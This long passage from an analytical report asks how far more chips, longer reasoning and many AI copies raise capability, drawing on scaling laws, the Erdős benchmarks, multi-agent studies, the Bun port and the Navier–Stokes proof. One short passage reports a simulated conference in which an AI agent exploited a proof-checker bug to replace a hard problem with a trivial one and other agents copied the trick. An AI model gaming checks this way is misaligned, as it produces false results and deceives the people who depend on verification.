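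Without better chips, electricity supply would limit scaling long before the laws of physics did. The world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts in January 2026, according to The Decoder. A thousand times as many chips of the same kind would need more than 10 terawatts, about three times as much electricity as the world generates.

A single very fast mind would also be difficult to cool. Doing the same thinking in a thousandth of the time uses at least as much energy, so the power rises at least a thousandfold. If a mind needs $10^{15}$ operations per second, about one chip's worth, the fast version would draw at least 700 kilowatts, which a few of today's densest server racks can handle. At $10^{17}$, it would draw at least 70 megawatts, as much as a large data centre. Engineers would have to spread out the chips to cool them, which would slow the mind because signals would have farther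 to travel.

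## How much smarter one system gets with more computation

An owner with a thousand times as many chips could run a thousand times as many copies, but could also use the chips to train a larger model of the same design or to let one copy work much longer on a single problem. If either made the individual system far more intelligent, scaling could produce one smarter than any person, without relying on a group of copies.

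### Training and prediction error

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Developers measure its errors by the loss, the average of $-\ln p$ over all tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always predicted the right token with certainty would have a loss of zero. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of many sizes and found that the loss $L$ falls with training compute $C$ according to a power law:

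$$L(C) = k\,C^{-0.05}$$

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates performance to resources. With the exponent of −0.05 used here, a thousand times the computation multiplies the loss by $1000^{-0.05} \approx 0.71$, a fall of 29%. Halving the loss takes $2^{20}$, or about a million, times the computation.

The philosopher Toby Ord finds it paradoxical that the AI industry treats this law as its great success. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he points out that the best-known graphs have logarithmic axes, cropped so that the line runs from corner to corner, which makes any power law look equally good. On the original chart, the loss falls from 6 to 3 while computation rises a millionfold. If accuracy is the reciprocal of loss, the computation required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the computation it requires grows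 as a fixed power rather than exponentially, but that power is rarely above 3, and Ord thinks they would rarely call a problem tractable if the power were 20. Better algorithms reduce the computation required by a factor of about three each year, but in Ord's view they don't change the shape of the curve. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that developers had managed to halve the loss once, that the next halving would take another millionfold increase in computation, and that after that "probably it's game over".

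A later DeepMind study, known as Chinchilla after its model, found a curve that bends even on logarithmic axes, so the returns were worse than a power law. Part of the reason is that some error is unavoidable. No reader can always guess which of several good words a writer will choose, so the loss can't fall to zero however large the model is.

The usual reply is that small falls in loss have brought large gains in ability. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much computation as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. By Kaplan's law, a step of that size cuts the loss by only 19%, but Ord agrees that each step was a perceptible leap. A thousandfold increase equals about 1.6 such steps. This comparison may overstate the benefit of scaling, since OpenAI also improved its data and methods between models.

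The loss could understate progress for two reasons. First, the reciprocal of loss is only one possible measure of accuracy. A model with a loss of 6 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among $e^6 \approx 400$ equally likely tokens, compared with $e^3 \approx 20$ at a loss of 3. Halving the loss, which took a million times the computation, therefore cut this number by a factor of 20.

The other reason is that the loss is an average, and most tokens are easy. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a hard problem, and learning to solve such problems raises the probability a model gives the right answer from 1% to almost 100%. This cuts the average loss by $-\ln(0.01)/1000$, or about 0.005, which is too small to notice on a chart that runs from 6 to 3.

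Ord accepts part of this reply. He writes that the real-world effects of AI may scale much better than the technical measures, and that the possible benefits could justify enormous costs. Both sides therefore accept the curve but disagree about how much ability a given fall in loss provides. No general rule converts one into the other. Researchers have reported abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew, but Genewein and colleagues note that some of these jumps may come from how the tests are scored. If a problem has ten steps and only a complete solution counts, raising a model's accuracy on each step from 80% to 95% raises the share of problems it solves from 11% to 60%. Smooth improvement on the steps can therefore look like a leap to someone who needs complete solutions.

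A thousandfold increase in training compute would also need much more data. The Chinchilla study found that developers get the best results when model size and data grow by roughly the same factor, which here means about 32 times as many weights and tokens. A developer who had used 15 trillion tokens would need about 470 trillion. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Simulations and practice tasks could supply more data, but if the model creates its own training material, the training counts as self-improvement.

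Kaplan's law also covers a shrinking share of training. Genewein and colleagues report that, over the past year, practice on synthetic tasks and carefully chosen data has started to match or overtake general text prediction as the most compute-intensive part of training. Less evidence has been published on this kind of training. In 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1 model's accuracy on a competition for strong high-school mathematicians rose by nearly equal amounts each time training compute was multiplied by the same factor, so each gain took several times as much compute as the last. Because scores can't exceed 100%, these results don't show whether the model would have kept improving on harder problems.

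### What the Epoch Capabilities Index can show

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures ability more directly than the loss does. It combines scores from many benchmarks, a method that Genewein and colleagues call benchmark stitching. In its basic form, a model of ability $A$ gets a score on a benchmark of difficulty $D$ of

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(A - D)}},$$

where $a$ sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Two models that never took the same test can still have comparable ratings if other models link their tests. As with Elo ratings, only the gaps between models carry information.

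The best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. The gain per unit of computation depends on how much of that rise came from better methods. The table is based on the assumptions that scores rise 14.5 points a year and that equal multiples of computation give equal gains. The growth rates are from Genewein and colleagues, but the calculation is only an illustration.

| Assumed cause of the rise | Yearly growth in that input | Points from a thousandfold increase |
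|---|---|---|
| More training compute only | 4 times | 72 |
| More compute, and algorithms 3 times as efficient | 12 times | 40 |
| More compute, and algorithms 6 times as efficient | 24 times | 32 |

The same record thus supports estimates that differ by more than a factor of two. Better training data and longer reasoning also raised the scores, but none of the rows includes them, so the effect of training compute may be smaller than all three estimates. The index can show that models are improving steadily, but separating the effect of scale from that of method would require training one design at several sizes and testing each version, as Kaplan's team did for the loss.

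Even a reliable figure of 40 points would be hard to interpret above the human level. It would predict higher scores on tests like today's, but those tests can't measure how much more a model improves once it scores near the maximum.

### Longer reasoning

A standard language model does about the same amount of arithmetic for every token, whether the next step is trivial or very hard. When it writes out its reasoning, it gets more computation for the hard steps and a place to keep intermediate results. It can also check its work and abandon a bad approach. A more elaborate method is search, in which the system produces several possible next steps, judges them, and continues from the most promising. (Repeated independent attempts are a cruder method, closer to running many copies.)

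The second half of OpenAI's o1 chart showed accuracy rising in much the same way with the computation used when the model runs. But Genewein and colleagues judge that today's models have fairly limited room to improve this way, that adding more computation soon leads to a plateau, and that longer reasoning alone would not turn a human-level AI into a superintelligence.

METR's cost data for 2025 models show such plateaus. Ord found that each agent's returns increase at first, with twice the spending allowing tasks more than twice as long, then start to diminish at what he calls the sweet spot. For Grok 4, a model from xAI, the cost per hour of human work rose from $0.40 at the sweet spot to $13 at the start of its final plateau. He places saturation at the point where 10% more spending lengthens the tasks by only 1%. If that rate held, a thousand times the spending would only about double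 the length of the tasks, since $1000^{0.1} \approx 2$. Some curves may look flatter than they should, because a few models kept working without giving an answer until their budget had almost run out.

People show no such plateau, since the cost of their work rises roughly in line with the length of the task. A human-level AI would also have to be able to complete longer tasks when given proportionally more time, at least up to the length that ordinary people can manage. The plateaus therefore partly reflect that the models of 2025 were below human level, which makes them weaker evidence about where a human-level system would level off.

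### Tests on unsolved mathematics

Unsolved problems better test whether more running time takes a system beyond what people have done. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and interest. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. Of the five models Epoch AI tried, only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved any, and it solved 2 of the 68.

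Further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups brought Astra's total to five. They appear in the paper by Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, with these costs:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run, so about eleven times the spending produced two and a half times as many solutions. The real multiple of spending may be nearer six, because the software charged Astra at an older model's prices, and the failed attempts in the benchmark run had actually used $545 to $572 each. This mistake gave Astra almost twice the intended budget, which also let it disprove problem 1, a conjecture from 1931, but the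 solution cost $405 and so didn't count toward the score.

Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that "spending more finds more", which the results support over a small range. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time but solved none of 56 other problems in 172 completed attempts, which suggests that much depends on whether a problem is within the model's abilities at all. The attempts cost about $1,100 each on average, less than four times the official budget. A thousand times that budget would be $300,000 per attempt, more than the whole experiment cost. The results can't show whether spending that much would let Astra solve many more problems.

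The Lean requirement makes the results harder to interpret, since a model may find a correct argument and then run out of money while formalising it. An OpenAI model had earlier disproved another of Erdős's conjectures in an 18-page paper, and the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. Some of the budget in these tests therefore went on translating arguments into Lean, which a human mathematician would not have had to do.

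By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. This is strong evidence that Astra's five solutions are not a ceiling for AI, but weak evidence about the effect of running time, because the solutions came from different systems with no common budget.

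A newer test compared a single model with a more expensive system built from it. First Proof (2026), a non-profit that tests AI on research mathematics, gave several systems ten problems that mathematicians had already solved in at most 12 pages. GPT-6 Astra alone answered 7 correctly for $36. ProofCouncil is a harness built on Astra that breaks a problem into steps, checks the work and calls the model many times. It answered 9 correctly for $1,888, so spending about 52 times as much reduced the number of failures from three to one.

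Ten problems are too few to fit a curve, and part of the improvement may have come from how people designed the harness. In the previous round, ProofCouncil answered 7 problems at a cost of $3,200, and Astra alone later matched that score for about a ninetieth of the cost. The problems were different, so the ratio is rough, but it suggests that a better model can replace a lot of extra running time.

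### Trading training for search in games

Games allow more careful measurements of this trade. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Jones trained programs modelled on AlphaZero to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with a chain of stones. Playing strength rose smoothly with computation, and Jones could use the board size and the desired strength to predict how much computation was needed. A developer could also reach the same strength with less training and more search during play.

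Jones was surprised that computation during play could so easily replace computation in training. His explanation is that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might arise. But the owner pays for training once and for search at every move, so extra search makes most sense for a few very valuable problems. Someone would probably use a superintelligence on problems like these.

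*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) analysed Jones's results on small boards and obtained an exponent of roughly 1.3 for training compute. If two programs have used $C_A$ and $C_B$, then A's odds of winning are about

$$\frac{P_A}{1-P_A} = \left(\frac{C_A}{C_B}\right)^{1.3}.$$

A program with twice the computation of its opponent has odds of about 2.5 to 1 of winning, or about 156 Elo points. With a thousand times the computation, the odds would be nearly 8,000 to 1, or 1,560 points, if neither program was close to perfect play. Each doubling adds the same number of points, but the odds grow faster than the computation. This gain is far larger than Kaplan's law seems to imply, though the programs learned from their own games, which counts as self-improvement in this report.

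Measuring the effect of computation on a finished program requires keeping the training fixed. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) does this with other data from Jones. Every program had used the same amount of search in training, 64 positions per move, and only the search during play varied, so all the differences in strength came from computation during play. The beginning of the curve was enough to predict the rest, which suggests that the gains were regular. They also had a limit, because no program can improve on perfect play.

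Chess engines have a longer record, but it is less clear. Algorithms improved along with computers, so the ratings that Felten discussed for Princeton CITP can't show how much a doubling of computation adds to the rating of a fixed program. If each doubling added 50 points, a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, would add 500 points, enough for an expected score of 95% against the same program without the extra computation. The total would be smaller if each doubling added less as play approached perfection.

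### Why search needs good judgment

A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves. To look one move further ahead, a program that tries every move needs 35 times as much computation, so a thousandfold increase lets it look about two moves further, one for each side. Except near the end of a game, it still has to stop before the game is over and estimate who is winning.

The quality of that estimate determines what search can achieve. A program that only counts pieces will take a queen and miss a slow attack on its king that lies beyond its search. A program with a good estimate can detect the danger earlier and ignore most of the 35 moves, so more computation goes into the few lines that matter.

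In mathematics, Lean can reliably check whether a finished proof is correct. But it can't check whether a partial proof is promising, so the model has to estimate that itself. Astra had Lean to check its finished proofs in all its attempts on the Erdős problems and still failed on most of them. In fields such as strategy or medicine, even the final answer may be hard to judge without waiting years for the result.

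More searching can make a system's answers worse if the method for checking them is flawed, because the search is more likely to find answers that exploit the flaw. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which AI agents worked on mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and other agents copied the trick. With a thousand times the computation, the agents would have produced more such false proofs until someone fixed the checker.

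Better judgment usually comes from built-in assumptions about which possibilities are worth considering. These make search practical, but Genewein and colleagues warn that they can also limit what a system can ever achieve. For example, a model that can process only a certain amount of text at once may never solve a problem that requires more, however long it runs. Larger models can learn some of their assumptions from data, which postpones the difficulty. Genewein and colleagues still expect returns to diminish at some point until researchers change the design, which goes beyond scaling.

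### What the theory guarantees

AIXI is the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. Real programs can only approximate it, but Genewein and colleagues note that some approximations are guaranteed to improve as they get more computation. In principle, then, one fixed design could go from far below human level to far above it through scaling alone.

The cost makes this guarantee almost useless in practice. One of Marcus Hutter's versions considers every possible program up to a length of $l$ bits and lets each run for up to $t$ steps before choosing an action. There are about $2^l$ such programs, so the work for each action is roughly

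$$t \cdot 2^{l}.$$

Each extra bit of program length doubles the computation the agent needs. With a thousand times the computation, it could consider programs ten bits longer, which is barely more than one typed character. A useful model of the world might take millions of characters to write down.

More practical versions consider far fewer possibilities. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built one that learned simple games, including a version of Pac-Man, without being given the rules. The computation was manageable because the system could represent only certain kinds of pattern, so built-in assumptions again limited what it could learn.

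Genewein and colleagues also see a possible link between AIXI and present methods. Predicting a vast amount of varied text is a way of compressing it, and AIXI uses an ideal form of compression to predict its surroundings. Training a large model might therefore approximate AIXI's predictor, and planning could supply the rest of AIXI. They consider these arguments incomplete and inconclusive. Even if the link is real, it would show only that scaling has no known theoretical ceiling. Researchers would still need experiments to measure the rate of improvement.

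### Evidence from brains

Brain scans usually show a correlation of about 0.2 to 0.3 between brain volume and IQ. At 0.25, volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores. A person whose brain is one standard deviation (roughly a tenth) larger than average would score about 4 points higher on average, which seems a small gain for the extra hardware.

A human brain is also about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the difference in ability is enormous, which looks like a large gain for the added size.

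The two comparisons can't both measure the effect of size alone. A chimpanzee's brain is nearly seven standard deviations smaller than the average human brain. If the correlation among humans held over that whole range, a chimpanzee would have an IQ of about 75, which is far too high. Either the effect of size is very different over larger ranges, or the gap between the species comes mostly from something else, such as wiring, a long childhood or language. Elephants make the second explanation more plausible, because their brains are about three times as large as ours but they aren't smarter than us.

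Brain size varies little among healthy adults, and differences in genes, health and schooling can easily hide a small effect of size on test scores. Some of those differences may also affect both brain size and test scores, so the correlation between the two may not show what extra tissue does. AI developers can train one design at several sizes on the same kind of data, a test nobody can run on people, so their experiments are a better guide to scaling than any comparison of brains.

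## What many copies can do together

Any improvement from running a thousand copies of an AI has to come from their number, because each copy is no smarter than the original. The simplest way to use them is to give every copy the same problem and let each work alone.

### Independent attempts

Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, all $n$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

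$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt at a problem has a 0.1% chance of success, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. If the chance per attempt is one in a million, a thousand attempts raise it only to 0.1%, and if it is zero, more attempts don't help.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, so using an average score in it can give the wrong result. Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of problems when it tries each one once. If it has a 10% chance on every problem, 50 attempts at each would solve more than 99% of them. If it always solves the same tenth of the problems and never solves the others, 50 attempts would still solve only 10%.

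GPT-6 Astra's record on the Erdős conjectures looks more like the second case. But if each of its 172 attempts at the 56 problems it never solved had a 1.7% chance of success, all 172 would still fail about one time in 20. At 1.7%, a thousand attempts at any one problem would almost certainly solve it. The results are therefore compatible with a thousand copies solving all 56 problems or none of them.

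Attempts by copies of one model are also not fully independent. If a model always chose its most probable next token, every copy would give the same answer to the same prompt. Developers avoid this by making the choice partly random, but the copies still have the same training and the same gaps in knowledge. If the model has learned something false, most copies will rely on it.

Shared errors reduce the value of combining answers. Suppose a thousand copies each estimate a quantity, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$. Averaging $n$ such estimates is only as accurate as averaging

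$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If $\rho$ is 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten independent judges, and a million copies are worth no more than that. Voting can even make matters worse. If a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a vote among a thousand copies will almost always select it.

### Recognising the right answer

When many copies attempt a problem, someone has to find the correct answer among the failures. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is correct, and a checker accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of a thousand attempts, it accepts about one correct answer and ten wrong ones. Running more copies increases both numbers in the same proportion, so only a better checker can raise the share of accepted answers that are correct.

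In mathematics, the proof checker Lean can filter out thousands of flawed arguments. But people still have to confirm that the statement Lean checked matches the original problem, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* explains.

Checking AI's work can be a substantial job. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Five outside physicists assessed the proof until 10 November, when they confirmed that about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

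Few other fields have anything like Lean, and doctors would still need trials to choose among a thousand proposed treatments.

### Dividing one job

Copies can also take different parts of the same job. Amdahl's law limits how much this speeds up the work, as it does for processors. If 95% of a job can be split and the rest depends on earlier steps, a thousand copies finish it about 20 times as fast as one. For them to finish even 500 times as fast, at least about 99.9% of the job would have to be splittable.

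This limit applies to finishing a fixed job sooner. The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people who get more processors often take on bigger jobs instead. Suppose three minutes of a one-hour job can't be divided and the other 57 can be shared. In the same hour, a thousand copies could do the three minutes of indivisible work and then 57 minutes each of the rest, about 950 times as much work as one copy. This works for a job like reading every published paper on a disease, but not for a chain of reasoning in which each result suggests the next.

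Amdahl's law also leaves out the time copies spend coordinating. In an invented example, a job takes one copy 1,000 hours, 950 of which can be shared, and each copy on the team adds six minutes of messages and merging to the total time. A team of about 100 would finish in roughly 70 hours, 14 times as fast as one copy. A team of 1,000 would need about 151 hours, because coordination alone would take 100. Whenever each new copy adds a fixed delay, there is a team size beyond which more copies slow the work down.

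### Experiments with small teams

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured what happens when AI agents share a job. The latest version of the study covers 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. A single agent competed with four kinds of team:

- **Independent:** the agents work alone, and a program joins their results without comparing them.
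- **Centralised:** a coordinator divides the work and checks what comes back.
- **Decentralised:** the agents discuss the problem with one another until they agree.
- **Hybrid:** a coordinator is in charge, but the agents can also exchange messages directly.

Each team had about the same total computing budget as the single agent. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change for the best and worst teams, so a change of +81% raises a 35% success rate to 63%.

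| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | Centralised, +81% | Independent, +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | Decentralised, +9% | Independent, −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | Decentralised, +6% | Independent, −11% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34% | Independent, +2% | Centralised, −19% |
| Repairing software | 52% | Hybrid, −2% | Independent, −15% |
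| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | Hybrid, −39% | Independent, −70% |

Across all teams and tasks, the average change was −0.3%. The large gains came in financial analysis, where one agent could study a company's filings while another read news about it and a third looked at its operations. A coordinator then combined their findings. A single agent had to go through these sources one at a time and covered each less thoroughly.

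A single agent could make an object in Minecraft, a building game, in a few steps by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting the object. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, though only the crafting job was necessary. The agents then used much of their budget telling one another things that a single agent could see for itself.

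Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This matters less for superintelligence, where the most important problems are ones a single copy usually fails to solve. How well a task can be divided is a better predictor of how much a team will help. Minecraft planning and financial analysis scored similarly on the study's measure of complexity, but teams did much worse than a single agent on Minecraft planning and much better on financial analysis.

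Kim and colleagues tested whether a few agents use a fixed amount of computation better than one agent does, which limits what their study can show about scaling. An owner with a thousand times the hardware could give every copy a full computing budget instead of dividing one agent's budget among the team. The teams in the study also had at most four members. The study's statistical model picked the best team structure in 87% of cases, but it explained only about 37% of the variation in results on combinations it had not seen. Extending it from four agents to thousands would be unwise.

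The independent teams' poor results are also not evidence against repeated attempts. The program that combined their work did not test the answers or keep the best one, so one agent's correct answer had no advantage over the other agents' errors.

### The port of Bun

Real projects have used much larger teams. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner had copies of Anthropic's Claude translate Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of code, and the job took 11 days and about 50 automated workflows (Sumner 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

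He estimated that a small team of engineers would have needed a year. If so, the copies finished about 33 times as fast. But each copy also writes code much faster than a person, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of having many copies.

Before dividing the work, Sumner spent about three hours with Claude deciding how to translate common patterns. Copies of Claude then worked out how long the program should keep each piece of data in memory, and he tried the process on three files. When he started on all 1,448 files, the copies began to disrupt one another within about two minutes, because they shared a folder and some ran commands that set aside or discarded changes there. Giving every copy its own folder would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned the commands and used four folders, with 16 copies working in each.

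At their peak, the 64 copies wrote about 1,300 lines per minute, but none of the code worked yet. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days, and copies then needed around 12 hours to fix about 1,600 errors that stopped the code from compiling. The remaining time was spent getting the program's commands to work, passing its tests and cleaning up the code. If those later stages had still taken the same time, even a million copies working on the translation could have saved only two of the 11 days. The later stages also used parallel copies, so adding more might have shortened them too, but each repair had to fit with the rest of the program.

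The result seems to be usable. Sumner said that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had used the new version since June. The software developer Simon Willison checked his own installation and found a Bun version number newer than any full public release (Willison, 2026).

Bun was unusually suitable for this approach. The existing program defined what every part of the new one should do, and its tests contained about a million checks that worked for either language. The port is good evidence that copies can do a large, well-defined job quickly, but weaker evidence about discovery, where there is no existing answer to translate. Sumner also monitored the work for most of the 11 days and changed the instructions when something went wrong, so the copies did not entirely organise themselves.

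### The Navier–Stokes effort

OpenAI used a far larger group on the Navier–Stokes problem, which had no known answer. The problem is whether the equations for a smoothly moving fluid can break down, with the speed rising to infinity in a finite time. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI's proof uses an outside force to push the fluid, which the official rules allow.

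The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). They finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version. The agents had exchanged 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens. At the human thinking pace that Epoch AI uses, those tokens equal roughly 2,200 working years of thought, though a token of AI reasoning may accomplish less than a token of human thought.

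The agents wrote about 48,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, for every message they sent, so they spent most of their effort working separately. 10,000 agents form about 50 million possible pairs, so most pairs can't have exchanged a message of their own. This limited communication may be why such a large group could function.

OpenAI staff did much of the organising. They gave groups of agents different versions of the problem and encouraged them to try different approaches. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity, in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others, including the group that succeeded.

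In late November 2026, the verification was strong but incomplete. The Clay institute said in September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Before the institute considers awarding a prize, its rules require a proof to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted by mathematicians. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed that the 166-page written proof was technically correct but had learned little from it.

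The Lean version does not confirm every step of that written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the two use different arguments in places. In one lemma, the written proof controls a function with four extra derivatives, while the Lean version needs five. An AI asked to translate a proof may instead find another one that works. In a simpler test, the researchers gave a chatbot a flawed proof of a true statement about a polynomial, and it returned a correct Lean proof.

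They did not claim that OpenAI's written proof was wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem therefore looks much better supported than the written explanation of it.

On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted a separate claim about a fluid with no outside force. Nobody outside their team had checked it when Hindustan Times described the two problems, because they had not released some of the numerical data it depends on.

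If OpenAI's result holds, a large group of AI agents has done something that generations of mathematicians had not. But the effort doesn't show how much the number of agents mattered. The model was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI replaced it during the work with a version that had been trained further. Mathematicians were also getting close to a solution. Scientific American reported that Buckmaster and Alpöge proved in August that the Euler equations can blow up, building on an approach by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before its release.

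A proper comparison would give the same model the same problems with one, 100 and 10,000 copies. One copy might have needed about a century to do the work that 10,000 did in 88 hours, so speed alone would make the larger group valuable. It is less clear whether one copy with a century and good notes would also have succeeded. If so, the group made a solution practical without making the model capable of anything fundamentally new.

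The effort cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Genewein and colleagues include this effort and the Bun port among the kinds of work that falling prices could make affordable to almost anyone. If prices fell fourfold each year, as they assume, an effort that cost $4 million would cost about $1,000 after six years.

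### How copies differ from a human workforce

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system, warned in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced workers have to stop and train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. Copies avoid the first problem, since a new copy can start with everything an experienced one knows.

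Copies avoid less of the second problem, the loss of information when agents communicate. Kim and colleagues point out that a single agent has its whole history available, while members of a team have to compress what they know into messages. They cite earlier work in which agents' views of their surroundings overlapped by only 34% after ten interactions. An owner could copy one agent's full memory to all the others, but each would need enough hardware to hold it, and their knowledge would start to differ again as soon as they returned to work.

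People gain a great deal from specialisation. In Adam Smith's 1776 example, ten workers who divided the steps of pin-making could produce 48,000 pins a day, while an untrained person working alone could not have made 20. Some of that gain came from practice at one step and from not switching between steps. An AI copy that already has all the necessary skills gains less from doing only one step.

Copies can still benefit from having different roles. Sumner had two copies review every piece of code that another copy wrote. The reviewers saw the changes but not the author's reasoning, and he told them to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, the code called a library to close a connection and free its memory later, but also freed that memory immediately, which could have crashed the program. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer noticed the mistake.

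The reviewer had the same weights as the author, so copies of one model can correct each other even when they have the same knowledge and ability. A fresh copy may notice an error because it starts without the reasoning that led to it. But copies can catch only mistakes that the model is able to recognise. If the model had never learned how the library freed its memory, a thousand reviewers could all have missed the fault.

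People in a group also differ in ability. In a random group of a thousand, the highest IQ score will typically be close to 150, and in a group of a million it will be above 170. A million copies of an average mind all have average ability, although some will get better results by luck.

Owners of AI systems can also find their best worker and copy it. OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof builds on methods that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". His remark is a good argument for copying when the approach is sound and much difficult work remains. But the original has to be as good as Balaban, and a machine with only average mathematical ability would not be.

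People can also make copies differ by giving them different instructions, reading or training. Too much communication can undo this, because copies may adopt a popular idea before anyone has tested the alternatives, much as the agents in the simulated conference copied a trick for cheating the proof checker. OpenAI's approach to Navier–Stokes was a compromise in which the groups explored separately at first and the staff later shared the ideas that looked most useful. Someone still had to choose those ideas, and a thousand copies with the same poor judgment would choose no better than one.

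## How far more thinking speeds up research

A group of AI copies could do a thousand times as much thinking as a research institute without making discoveries a thousand times as fast. Growth economists relate research effort to progress with a simple equation, and its result depends mostly on two exponents.

### The research equation

Let $A$ be the level a field has reached, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the harvest from a hectare of land, and let $S$ be the number of researchers. A common form of the equation is

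$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \alpha\, S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}.$$

The left side is the field's growth rate, and $\alpha$ sets the overall pace. If the exponent $\lambda$ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because parallel efforts partly duplicate one another, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains. Economists call this "stepping on toes". The exponent $\beta$ describes how much harder ideas become to find. If it is above zero, every advance makes the next advance of the same percentage require more research.

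At any given level of $A$, a thousand times as many researchers raise the rate of progress by a factor of $1000^{\lambda}$. This is 1,000 if $\lambda$ is 1, about 178 if it is 0.75 and about 32 if it is 0.5. Economists have not agreed on a value, and some have considered values above 1 because researchers can also help one another. Duplication is probably worse when the workforce grows suddenly, as it would if an owner started a million copies overnight, than when it grows over decades.

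If the same researchers instead worked a thousand times as fast, and their experiments sped up too, the rate of progress would rise by the full factor of 1,000, whatever $\lambda$ is. A hundred of them would do a thousand years of work in one year, and they would duplicate no more work than before because each could still read the others' results before choosing the next project. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, they would make progress about 32 times as quickly as 100,000 ordinary researchers.

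Hardware can supply extra copies more easily than extra speed. An owner who ran 50 times as many researchers at 20 times the speed would have a thousand times the labour. If $\lambda$ were 0.5 and experiments again kept up, progress would be $20 \times \sqrt{50}$, or about 141, times as fast.

$S$ counts only researchers, so copies of a median person might add almost nothing to $S$ in particle physics, though they could be useful in fields where much of the work is routine.

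### Ideas that get harder to find

The best-known evidence on $\beta$ comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which examined Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

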